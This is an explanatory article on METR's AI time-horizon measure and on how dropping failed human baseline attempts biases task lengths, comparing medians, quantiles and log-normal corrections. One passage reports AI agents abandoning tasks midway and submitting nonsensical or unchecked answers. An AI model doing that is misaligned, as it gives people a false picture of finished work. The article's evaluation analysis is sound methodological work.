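# How to measure the length of a task when some people fail to finish it: alternatives to averaging only the successful attempts

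## How is the length of a task measured today?

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. An AI system has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They tested models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the horizon of the best ones had doubled roughly every seven months, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

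A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figures are also rough. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

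The scale requires a human time for every task. METR gets most of these times by paying skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks. On the longer tasks, close to half of their attempts fail. The usual rule averages the times of the successful attempts and ignores the rest. Using that average as the task's length is statistically defensible, but so are other choices.

### Why use human time at all?

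An ordinary benchmark measures the share of its tasks that a system solves. Within a few years the scores approach 100%, researchers write a harder benchmark, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old ones on one scale. David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, gave this as the motivation in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The time a task takes people provides a common scale. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose embeddings (the vectors that stand for its inputs) have been scrambled takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours.

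The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pressed Rein on the difference between time and difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long as people who can multiply two two-digit numbers, yet far fewer people can do the first. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. If everyone attempting a task has the relevant background, the time they take should track something closer to the number of actions the task requires. He admitted this idea is "mushy" and hard to pin down.

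The "human time" for a task is best read as the time a competent newcomer needs to complete it. METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without prior familiarity with it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

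### The tasks and the attempts

The 2025 paper uses three task sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributes 97 tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. In a 56-minute task, the person writes a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, they must make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) adds seven open-ended machine learning problems, to which METR assigns a flat eight hours instead of a measured time. The third set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), has 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote it because models as weak as GPT-2 fail at nearly everything longer.

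For an HCAST task, a baseliner works in the same computing environment as the AI agents and tries to reach a target score. METR records the screen and audio to prevent cheating. It pays baseliners for their full time budget of up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. This set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is longer than some SWAA tasks take. For SWAA, three or four METR employees therefore answered the questions for each task in a purpose-built web application.

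Kwa and colleagues counted 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. On SWAA, 236 of 249 attempts (95%) succeeded. The SWAA rate is high partly because they started with 71 tasks and removed those that more than one baseliner failed. Another 21 tasks, all from HCAST, had no human baseline to average, so researchers estimated their lengths from quality-assurance runs and the times of similar tasks.

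The paper's appendix instead reports that the same 286 successes came from "approximately 460" attempts, all on HCAST, which would make the success rate 62%. The hundred or so attempts missing from this count may be those on RE-Bench, where people worked to maximise a score over a fixed period and had no set point at which the task was complete. This is a guess, as Kwa and colleagues do not reconcile the two numbers. The 460 may also include attempts that METR excluded for reasons other than failure, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Depending on the count, between 38% and 49% of the attempts are not used to measure the length of any task.

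### From successful times to one number

Having set the failures aside, METR takes the geometric mean of the times that remain. For successful times $t_1, \dots, t_n$ this is

$$t = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n)^{1/n}$$

which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the times and then undoing the logarithm. The result is the success-only average, and it becomes the task length.

Kwa and colleagues used a geometric mean partly because they found baseline times to be roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, taking twice as long as the typical person is about as common as taking half as long. An arithmetic mean adds up hours, so slow people affect it much more than fast people do. The geometric mean works on ratios, so someone who takes twice as long and someone who takes half as long affect it equally. They also chose it because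 it predicted the performance of AI models better.

According to METR's January note, averages would be about 25% higher with an arithmetic mean than with a geometric mean. This gap also indicates how much successful people's times vary. For a log-normal quantity, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of $\exp(s^2/2)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the logged times. A 25% gap implies $s \approx 0.67$, so roughly two thirds of successful people would finish within a factor of two of the typical time. The true spread is probably somewhat wider, because the measured gap between the two means tends to be too small when each task has only a few successes.

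An invented task makes the rule concrete. Seven baseliners attempt it, each with a time budget of eight hours:

| Baseliner | Time spent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | success |
| B | 3 hours | success |
| C | 4 hours | success |
| D | 6 hours | success |
| E | 2.5 hours | gave up |
| F | 8 hours | ran out of time |
| G | 8 hours | ran out of time |

The success-only average uses the first four rows:

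$$(2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 6)^{1/4} = 144^{1/4} \approx 3.46 \text{ hours}$$

or about 3 hours 28 minutes. The arithmetic mean of the same four times is 3.75 hours. If D had needed three hours instead of six, the geometric mean would fall by 16%, and it would fall by the same 16% if A had needed one hour instead of two. The arithmetic mean would fall by 20% in D's case and 7% in A's.

The calculation leaves out the 18.5 hours that E, F and G worked, out of 33.5 hours for all seven people. The task's measured length would still be 3.46 hours if those three had never tried it, or if thirty more people had tried and failed. Four of the seven people succeeded, or 57%, which is between the two success rates that the 2025 paper allows for its longer tasks, so the example is not unusually bad.

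### From task lengths to a time horizon

The AI system then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. Every run counts as a success or a failure; where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. The last step is to fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

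Here $p$ is the probability that the system succeeds at a given task, and $t$ is the task's length, which is the success-only average wherever one exists. The logistic (or sigmoid) function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The fit estimates $\beta$ and $h$ for the AI system. The slope $\beta$ controls how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero, so $p = \sigma(0) = 1/2$.

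With natural logarithms, the formula gives the odds of success as $p/(1-p) = (h/t)^\beta$. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a four-hour task its odds of success are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. On the invented task, at 3.46 hours, its probability of success is 37%. On a 30-minute task its odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. Real slopes are a little shallower. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1.

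Many tasks are near-variants of each other, so METR weights each task by $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family, to keep large families from dominating the fit.

The method borrows from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics behind many standardised tests. Test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers, but METR fixes the difficulty in advance, at $\log t$, and estimates only the AI system's ability. This lets METR express ability in hours, but it also means the fit cannot correct wrong task lengths. If every $t$ were doubled, $h$ would double too.

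The shape of the curve is a separate source of error. The formula treats each tenfold increase in human time as an equal step in difficulty for the AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the relationship to curve. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. In its own check, METR (2026) found that the logistic curve is sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks, and that reasonable alternative curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. These corrections do not change the human times used to fit the curve.

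### Does the rule still stand?

As of May 2026, METR still measured the length of most tasks by the geometric mean of successful completion times, and used expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests for the others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current measurements, describes this procedure and has an update log that runs to 8 May. The task suite had changed in January, when METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. Even so, METR warns on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

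Measured human times are also scarcest for long tasks. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, according to METR's January note, which credits the observation to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. When a task has no baseline, its length is someone's estimate, so the choice of average doesn't affect it.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks with much longer estimated human times than the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The success-only rule described above was used in the 2025 paper and Time Horizon 1.1, and may not apply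 to the new tasks.

Nine days later, the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) revisited the original analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and objected that the fit treats each $t$ as if it were known exactly. A length based on two successes counts the same as one based on ten, and failed attempts don't affect it.

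## Why are failures left out, and what does that cost?

Kwa and colleagues gave a practical reason and a principled one for dropping failed attempts. The practical reason was that they had too few failures. To use failures well, they would have needed to estimate, for every task, the share of people who succeed within one hour, within two hours and so on. The principled reason was that they wanted to exclude failures whose causes do not apply to AI systems. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for no clear reason, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

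Attempts are indeed scarce. The 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench come to about seven per baselined task, as many as in the invented example. When four people out of seven succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 18% to 90%, and a curve needs many such rates. More attempts would also be expensive. Kwa said in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), a critical post by the pseudonymous abstractapplic, that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining.

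A small sample is a reason for wide error bars, but not much of a reason to discard half the data. Seven attempts are too few to determine a curve, but they do show that three people failed. Rein acknowledged on AXRP that when someone with reasonable expertise fails, that is evidence that the task is harder. He said it would be nice to use this evidence, though he thought METR would need more attempts per task to do so effectively. The case for leaving out failures therefore rests mostly on the principled reason.

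The evidence for it is mixed. The contractors who worked on issues from METR's own repository often didn't know the tools. They asked, for example, what DVC (a program for tracking versions of data) is. The AI models knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. When a person fails because they don't know a tool that the AI system already knows, their failure is a poor measure of how hard the task is for the AI system.

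AI agents, like people, sometimes give up on a task too early, though not out of boredom. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classed 16 as premature abandonment, in which the agent stops midway and submits a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution. They classed 8 of 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model the same way. Newer models may behave differently.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule of averaging only successes underestimates task lengths, which makes AI systems look less capable than they are. They expect the bias to be worst on longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. Newer models are the ones that solve long tasks, so the rule may also understate how fast AI systems are improving.

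### What the pay rewarded

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the HCAST paper's terms for paying baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time baseliners spent on the task. Whoever finished fastest got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average.

Suppose someone earns $80 an hour on tasks that average four hours, with a $160 bonus for success and another $320 for being fastest. The hourly pay is the same on every task, so only the bonuses make one task more attractive than another. If they are stuck and think they have a 10% chance of finishing, the success bonus is worth $16 in expectation, compared with $112 on a fresh task with a 70% chance, so they do better to move on. They may also do better to submit a doubtful answer now than to spend two more hours checking it.

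Kwa and colleagues acknowledge both effects. METR tried to collect as many successful attempts as it could, so its payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and go where they expected to earn more.

METR's reasoning is somewhat circular. A failed attempt adds nothing to an average of successes, so METR had good reason to move people who got stuck to other tasks. Because those people stopped early, their failures are hard to interpret, which is a large part of METR's case for ignoring failures. Under a rule that used failures, METR might have paid people to keep going, and the failures would have been more informative.

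abstractapplic, who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, argues that early quitting and the eight-hour cut-off both push measured times down, especially on difficult tasks. Their example compares two tasks. One takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and the other anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, with every time in the range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, so both tasks get the same measured length. But 78% of people finish the first task and only 7% finish the second.

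### Critics who think the times are too long

Witkin concludes that the same pay scheme inflates the times. People on an hourly rate earn more by working slowly, and since only the fastest person gets the speed bonus, most have little reason to hurry. This is right if a baseliner has no other task waiting. Otherwise, an hour spent on the next task earns the same $80, plus a chance at another bonus. Witkin reports that 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each, but this doesn't show how often they had another task waiting.

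Witkin's stronger objections concern who the baseliners were and what they knew. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he puts the number of successful attempts at around three per task, with the same person often attempting several tasks. METR calculated no confidence intervals for the human times. The baseliners also lacked context. In 50 recordings that METR reviewed, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Witkin also cites the much faster times of METR's own maintainers, and concludes that the baseline times are inflated, which inflates the estimates of AI capabilities.

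METR did not comment before his article appeared, but it concedes part of this elsewhere. On the page with its current measurements, METR says its task lengths probably overestimate the time a human expert would need, because experts know more about their own work than baseliners do. In its January note, which answers critics in general, METR calls its conventions reasonable judgement calls and accepts that other conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It also confirms there that its task lengths would go up if it took an unsuccessful attempt of X hours to mean that the task needs more than X hours.

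METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than the level. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length should not change the doubling time much. Witkin disagrees, because experts might shorten the long tasks far more than the short ones, which would narrow the range of task lengths and make AI progress look slower. Correcting for the dropped failures would lengthen the long tasks most, which would widen the range and make progress look faster.

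Other errors make long tasks look too long. For some tasks without a baseline, METR based its estimate on hours reported by a tester whom the task's author had recruited. abstractapplic points out that the author and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. If easier tasks are measured as too short and harder ones are estimated as too long, progress would look steeper than it is. Yet when abstractapplic removed the estimated tasks, the trend hardly changed. They tentatively suggested that this was because the AI systems of the time almost never solved those tasks, and warned that this would not protect results for later systems.

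The other error comes from noise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) argues that the length estimates for most of the longest tasks are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy measurements tend to be exaggerated. The same post lists accounting for failed baselines among the reasonable changes that METR had not yet made. Nobody has combined all these errors in one calculation, so we don't know whether the estimates for the longest tasks are too high or too low overall.

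How much the baseliners' motivation matters depends on the measure. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 directly with METR's baseliners and gets a horizon of 444 billion minutes, which its author warns against taking literally. The figure drops to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people are assumed to do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

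### What a failed attempt reveals

Any rule that treats all failures alike, whether it drops them or counts them, lumps together attempts that have little in common.

Running out of time is the simplest case. F and G worked on the invented task for the full eight hours without succeeding, so each would have needed more than eight hours. METR's principled reason doesn't justify ignoring them, unless they were slow only because they lacked the right background.

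A wrong answer is harder to interpret. Submitting ends an HCAST attempt, and Kwa and colleagues mention submitting too early as the one common way for a single mistake to ruin an attempt. Someone who submits a wrong answer after three hours had not solved the task by then, but they may have been ten minutes from fixing a slip, or they may have misunderstood the task entirely. Some tasks also involve luck. Suppose everyone works for an hour and then has to guess, and one guess in three is right. The success-only average is one hour, and more time would not have helped the people who guessed wrong. These failures are relevant to AI agents, which also submit wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be larger where people fail because of problems that AI systems share, such as guessing.

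E gave up after 2.5 hours. E may have been stuck and would have needed twenty hours, or may have been half an hour from finishing and left for a better-paid task. When Kwa and colleagues reviewed attempts, they saw people quit tasks that seemed within their abilities, and they say it is unclear how this distorts the times of successful attempts. The statistical treatment depends on which explanation fits most people who quit.

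When someone fails a task because they lack the expertise, the failure partly reflects how METR matched people to tasks. Leaving that person out makes sense if task length is supposed to describe qualified people, but someone has to judge who is qualified without looking at the result. If failing counted as proof of too little expertise, every qualified person would succeed by definition, and a task that nine in ten specialists fail would look no harder than one they all finish.

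Dropping interrupted attempts causes a bias, even when the interruption has nothing to do with the task, such as a phone call. Suppose that in every hour of work there is a 10% chance of an interruption that ends the attempt. Someone who needs two hours then has an 81% chance of finishing, and someone who needs eight hours has a 43% chance. Fast people are therefore over-represented among the successes, although the interruptions are random. METR is right that an interrupted attempt isn't evidence of a hard task, but that doesn't mean the hours before the interruption can be ignored.

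Kwa and colleagues say that a "substantial fraction" of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI systems, but they give no number. The size of the bias depends on that fraction.

### How large is the bias when everyone who fails runs out of time?

Suppose that the times all qualified people would need are log-normal, with median $m$, and that the logged times have standard deviation $s$. Everyone works until they succeed or reach the time budget $B$. Define

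$$z = \frac{\log B - \log m}{s}$$

Here $z$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the budget and the typical person's time. The success rate is $\Phi(z)$, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of that curve at $z$.

The success-only average uses only the people to the left of $z$. The slope of $\varphi$ at any point $x$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, so

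$$\int_{-\infty}^{z} x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = -\varphi(z)$$

and the mean of the bell curve to the left of $z$ is $-\varphi(z)/\Phi(z)$. Multiplying by $s$ and adding $\log m$ turns this into the mean logged time of the people who succeed:

$$E[\log T \mid T \le B] = \log m - s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Undoing the logarithm gives the value that the geometric mean of the successful times approaches as the number of attempts grows:

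$$\text{success-only average} = m \times \exp\left(-s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}\right)$$

The exponential factor is always below 1, and it shrinks as the success rate falls or as people's times become more spread out. With $s = 0.78$, which METR estimated from tasks with several successful attempts, and a budget of eight hours, the formula gives:

| Success rate | Factor | True median | Success-only average |
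|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | 2.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.54 | 8.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 30% | 0.40 | 12.0 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 10% | 0.25 | 21.7 hours | 5.5 hours |

From the top row to the bottom row, the true median grows more than sevenfold, while the average of successful attempts slightly more than doubles. That average cannot exceed the eight-hour budget, however hard the task is. Filan worried on AXRP that timing only the people who can do a task might compress the range of difficulty, and this does happen when the time budget is fixed.

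These factors may understate the bias. The time budget cuts off slow people, so successful times vary less than everyone's times would, and an $s$ estimated from successes is probably too small. If half the people time out, the standard deviation of the logarithms of the successful times is about 60% of the true one. A measured 0.78 would then imply a true $s$ of about 1.29, and the factor at a 50% success rate would be 0.36 instead of 0.54. This is close to a worst case, since METR's estimate also draws on tasks that most people completed.

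In the invented example, the success-only average is 3.46 hours. If E, F and G all count as having run out of time, the success rate is 57%, the factor is 0.59, and the corrected median is about 5.9 hours. If E quit for an irrelevant reason and is excluded, four of six people succeeded, the factor is 0.65, and the corrected median is about 5.3 hours. Four successes are too few for either figure to be precise. But accepting METR's principled reason for excluding E removes only a small part of the correction, because F and G still count as having run out of time.

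In METR's real data, however, the people who failed can't all have run out of time. Ho (2025) notes in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that the baseliners' success rate falls from around 100% on four-second tasks to around 50% on one-hour tasks. If a typical person needs an hour and $s$ is 0.78, fewer than 1 person in 200 should need more than eight hours. Unless the budgets for those tasks were far shorter than that, nearly all the people who failed must have quit, submitted a wrong answer or stopped for some other reason. This supports METR's account of the failures, which Ho also accepts.

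Letting people set their own time limit does not remove the bias. The factor by which the measured length understates the true median depends on the success rate and $s$, and the time budget has no separate effect, so the factor would be the same if everyone who hadn't finished by a certain point chose to give up. For a task with a measured length of one hour and a 50% success rate, the true median could then be nearly two hours. If quitting were unrelated to how long people would have needed, the true median would be much closer to one hour.

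### Four things "task length" could mean

The bias discussed so far is the gap between the success-only average and the median time of all qualified people. This treats that median as the true length of the task, but other definitions are possible. Kwa and colleagues describe a time horizon using the time people "typically take", which is ambiguous. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original measure more exactly, as human time conditional on success.

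Take a task that half of all qualified people finish within eight hours, with $s = 0.78$ and an eight-hour budget. With unlimited data and no errors of any kind, its length is still one of four numbers:

| Target quantity | Length |
|---|---|
| Time given success (geometric mean) | 4.3 hours |
| Median time across all qualified people | 8.0 hours |
| Time with an unlimited budget (arithmetic mean) | 10.8 hours |
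| Total effort until someone succeeds | 12.7 hours |

Time given success is the average time people take when they finish the task within the budget. It changes with the budget. Successful attempts by the same people at the same task would average 2.6 hours with a four-hour budget and 6.2 hours with a sixteen-hour one. Of the four, this is probably the closest to what Rein meant by factoring out expertise and counting the actions a task requires.

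The median across all qualified people is the time by which half of them have finished. It doesn't depend on whether someone in the slower half would need nine hours or ninety, so once half the people succeed within the time budget, extending the budget doesn't change it. The median is also the natural human counterpart to a 50% success rate for an AI system.

To find the time with an unlimited budget, METR would need to know how long F and G would have taken. In a log-normal population the geometric mean of everyone's time equals the median, so the 10.8 hours in the table reflects the choice of an arithmetic mean. A larger difficulty is that some people might never finish, in which case the average of everyone's time doesn't exist, though the median still may.

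Total effort matters to someone paying for the work, because they hire one person after another until somebody succeeds and pay for the failures too. Here each person works 6.4 hours on average before succeeding or running out of time, and it takes two people on average to get one success. METR adjusted task lengths this way on several other organisations' benchmarks where it had or could estimate human success rates. It chose not to adjust its own tasks because many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, and it noted that leaving them unadjusted may make its horizons on those tasks too low relative to other domains.

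Much of the disagreement over estimators is about which of these numbers to estimate. If task length means time given success, the success-only average estimates it directly, and dropping the failures does no harm. Kwa and colleagues admit that their rule makes lengths too short, which only makes sense if they wanted to estimate something else, such as the median or the time with an unlimited budget. A defender of the rule and a critic like abstractapplic could agree about every attempt on a task and still assign it different lengths.

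Witkin raises a different kind of objection, about which people METR timed. Timing a different population would change all four numbers. Even after we choose a definition of length, the length of the invented task still depends on why E stopped after two and a half hours, unless the definition is time given success.

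## Can a median be used when some people fail?

A median depends only on the order in which people finish, so it can include people whose finishing times are unknown. On the invented task, A, B, C and D finish in 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours. E, F and G, who don't finish, go after them in any order. The middle person of the seven is the fourth, D, so the median is 6 hours.

For the same task, the geometric mean of the four successful times is 3.46 hours, and their median is between 3 and 4 hours. Using a median instead of a geometric mean therefore barely changes the result if the failures are left out. The median rises to 6 hours only because it now includes the failures, E, F and G.

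D comes fourth however long F and G would have needed beyond their eight hours, so their finishing times don't have to be guessed. The median works only if more than half of the people succeed, because otherwise the person in the middle has no finishing time. Everyone must also have the same time budget. If F had been stopped after four hours, F might have finished in five with more time, ahead of D, and the median would be 5 hours. The Kaplan-Meier median, a tool from survival analysis, handles unequal stopping times.

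The figure of 6 hours is an estimate of the median time across all qualified people. The log-normal correction gave 5.9 hours for the same data, but it required assuming a shape for the distribution of times and a value for its spread. Ranking the times requires neither assumption. The two estimates are this close partly by luck, since there were only seven people.

Usability researchers, who time people using software, already rank failures this way. Rummel's guide for practitioners, *About Time* (2020), places anyone who gave up, gave a wrong answer or hit the time limit after the slowest successful person. Practitioners can enter any very long time for these people, since only their rank matters.

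### How noisy is the median of a few attempts?

Suppose an eighth person attempts the invented task. If they finish in under 4 hours, the middle two people are C and D, and the median drops to 5 hours. If they run out of time, exactly half the group has succeeded, and we can conclude only that the median is at least 6 hours.

Each failure can shift the median more in a smaller group. If only A, B and D had attempted the task, the median would be 3 hours. Adding F would raise it to 4.5 hours, and then adding G would raise it to 6. The success-only average would stay at 3.3 hours throughout.

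Ranks also give a confidence interval for the median. Each person has a 50% chance of being faster than the true median, so the number of people who are faster is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With seven people, the interval from the second fastest to the second slowest contains the true median 87.5% of the time. On the invented task, this interval runs from 3 hours to an unknown time beyond 8 hours. With three people, even the full range from fastest to slowest misses the true median 25% of the time.

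Usability research gives a reason to prefer the geometric mean to the median when samples are small. *Average Task Times in Usability Tests* (Sauro and Lewis, 2010) used simulations with data from 61 usability tasks that had large samples, and found that the geometric mean estimated the centre of the population with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. An earlier simulation study, *The effects of running fewer subjects on time-on-task measures* (Cordes, 1993), found that sample medians tended to be too long, by as much as 10% in one case. Cordes also warned that a mean is too short when some people exceed the time limit, and advised against relying on measured times at all with samples of about five.

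The bias in the median matters less for time horizons, because the time-horizon formula uses the logarithm of the task length. The bias arises because task times are skewed. A sample median that is twice the true value is off by more hours than one that is half the true value, but for log-normal times the errors balance out in the logarithm.

The median is still noisier than the geometric mean. If all seven people finish and their times are log-normal, its standard error on the log scale is about 21% larger. With a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logged times, a typical error is a factor of 1.43 for the median and 1.34 for the geometric mean. When half the people run out of time, the success-only average is too short by a factor of nearly two. That error goes in the same direction on every task, so adding more tasks doesn't cancel it. Using the median to remove it seems worthwhile despite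 the small increase in noise.

### What if half or more of the people fail?

If D had also run out of time, only three of the seven people would have succeeded, and the median would be "more than 8 hours". That is correct, but fitting the time horizon requires a number. Entering 8 hours would assign the same length to tasks that typically take nine hours and tasks that typically take ninety. Dropping such tasks would remove the kind needed to test new AI systems.

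Chance makes this worse. Suppose that four in seven of all qualified people would finish a task within the budget. A random group of seven of them still has a 35% chance of containing fewer than four successes, which leaves the task without a median. Such groups contain more slow people than usual, so if METR kept only the tasks with a median, the lengths it kept would be too short on average.

Many tasks would have no median, because METR's baseliners succeed only about half the time on one-hour tasks, as Ho noted, and often less on the longest ones. On very short tasks, nearly everyone succeeds, so the success-only average is already close to the median. Ranking the failures helps most on tasks between these extremes. If 60% to 75% of people finish and the rest run out of time, the success-only average is roughly 30% to 40% too short, and the median corrects this without any model.

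### What about people who quit early?

F and G belong after D because they worked longer than D without finishing. Ranking E after D is an assumption, because E stopped after 2.5 hours and D took 6. If E would have finished after 3.5 hours in total, the median would be 4 hours. If E is left out, six people remain and the median is halfway between C and D, at 5 hours. Both figures are above the success-only average. When nobody knows why people quit, one can still put bounds on the answer.

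Rummel considers it safe to assume that people who give up would have taken very long. This assumption is harder to defend for METR's baseliners, whose pay encouraged them to leave when another task looked more profitable. If a phone call or a system failure cuts someone off, Rummel ranks them by the time of the interruption rather than last, because they might have finished right afterwards. This corrects less for the missing time than ranking them last would. When it is unclear why someone stopped, Rummel advises practitioners to try different placements and see which are plausible, and tells scientists to design experiments that leave no doubt about the reason.

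Wrong answers can make even the lower bound misleading. In the earlier example, where people work for an hour and then make a guess that has a one-in-three chance of being right, ranking the failures last gives a median of "more than one hour", which wrongly suggests that most people needed longer.

### Can a lower quantile replace the median?

When too few people succeed for a median, it may still be possible to find the lower quartile, which is the time by which a quarter of everyone who tried has succeeded. Failures are again ranked last. On the invented task, the lower quartile is the second-fastest time, 3 hours, because one success in seven is less than a quarter and two are more. It would still be 3 hours if C and D had run out of time. It also depends less on when E would have finished, and is between 2.5 and 3 hours whatever that time is.

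Defining a task's length as the time within which the fastest quarter of people finish it changes what a time horizon means. A system with a two-hour horizon then succeeds half the time on tasks that the fastest quarter of people finish within two hours. The measure therefore compares an AI system's typical performance with that of unusually fast people, and it depends heavily on whether the group happens to include a few experts.

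Every task has to be measured by the same quantile. Suppose METR gave people eight hours per task, and used the median when more than half of them finished and the lower quartile otherwise. Suppose also that the natural logs of the completion times had a standard deviation of 0.78. A task that just over half of people finish would have a length of almost 8 hours. A harder task that only 30% finish would have a true median of 12 hours but a lower quartile of 7.1 hours, so it would be measured as shorter than the easier task.

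It is possible to convert a lower quartile into a median, but only by assuming a distribution. For log-normal times with a standard deviation of $s$ in the logged times,

$$\text{lower quartile} = \text{median} \times \exp(-0.674\,s)$$

With $s = 0.78$, the 3 hours on the invented task imply a median of 5.1 hours. With $s = 1.29$, which the measured spread would imply if half the people timed out, the median would be 7.2 hours. If $s$ were the same for every task, which nobody has shown, using lower quartiles throughout would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

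### What does the fastest time measure?

Some cybersecurity benchmarks measure a task's length by the fastest person or team instead of a typical one. They take their tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions and rates each by its first solve time, the time until the first team solved it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

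Nobody who failed can have been the fastest, so failures raise no difficulty here. The number of entrants does. If a share $F(t)$ of entrants would solve a task within time $t$, the chance that none of $n$ independent entrants has solved it by then is $(1 - F(t))^n$. The typical fastest time is the point at which this chance is one half. For a task with log-normal times, a median of 6 hours and $s = 0.78$, that gives:

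| Entrants | Typical fastest time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 hours |
| 10 | 1.9 hours |
| 100 | 53 minutes |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes |

The task is the same in every row. Two tasks with the same median time can also have very different first solve times if the spread of times differs. If $s$ were 1.29 and the median still 6 hours, the fastest of 1,000 entrants would typically need about 6 minutes instead of 30.

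The competitions in *Cybench* had between about 500 and 4,493 teams, but the number of teams that tried any one task is unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that first solve times depend on the competition, because the competitors differ and because the researchers had to calculate the times differently. For the 17 tasks from Hack The Box, a company that runs such contests, they found no record of first solves. They instead used the fastest time, counted from the start of the competition, among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. A team outside this group may have been faster. For one task from another competition, they used an announcement, 32 minutes in, that ten teams had already solved it.

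First solve times were still useful for ranking the tasks by difficulty. Of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one of the eight AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested. No model solved a task with a longer first solve time without hints. But a time horizon requires accurate durations, and a task first solved in 11 minutes may take a typical competitor hours.

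### The typical solver in a competition

Competitions can also supply typical times. In the Palisade Research study *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) estimated a time horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, a large Hack The Box contest held in March 2025. They measured difficulty as Hack The Box does, by the median time from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag. They found that AI agents could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour.

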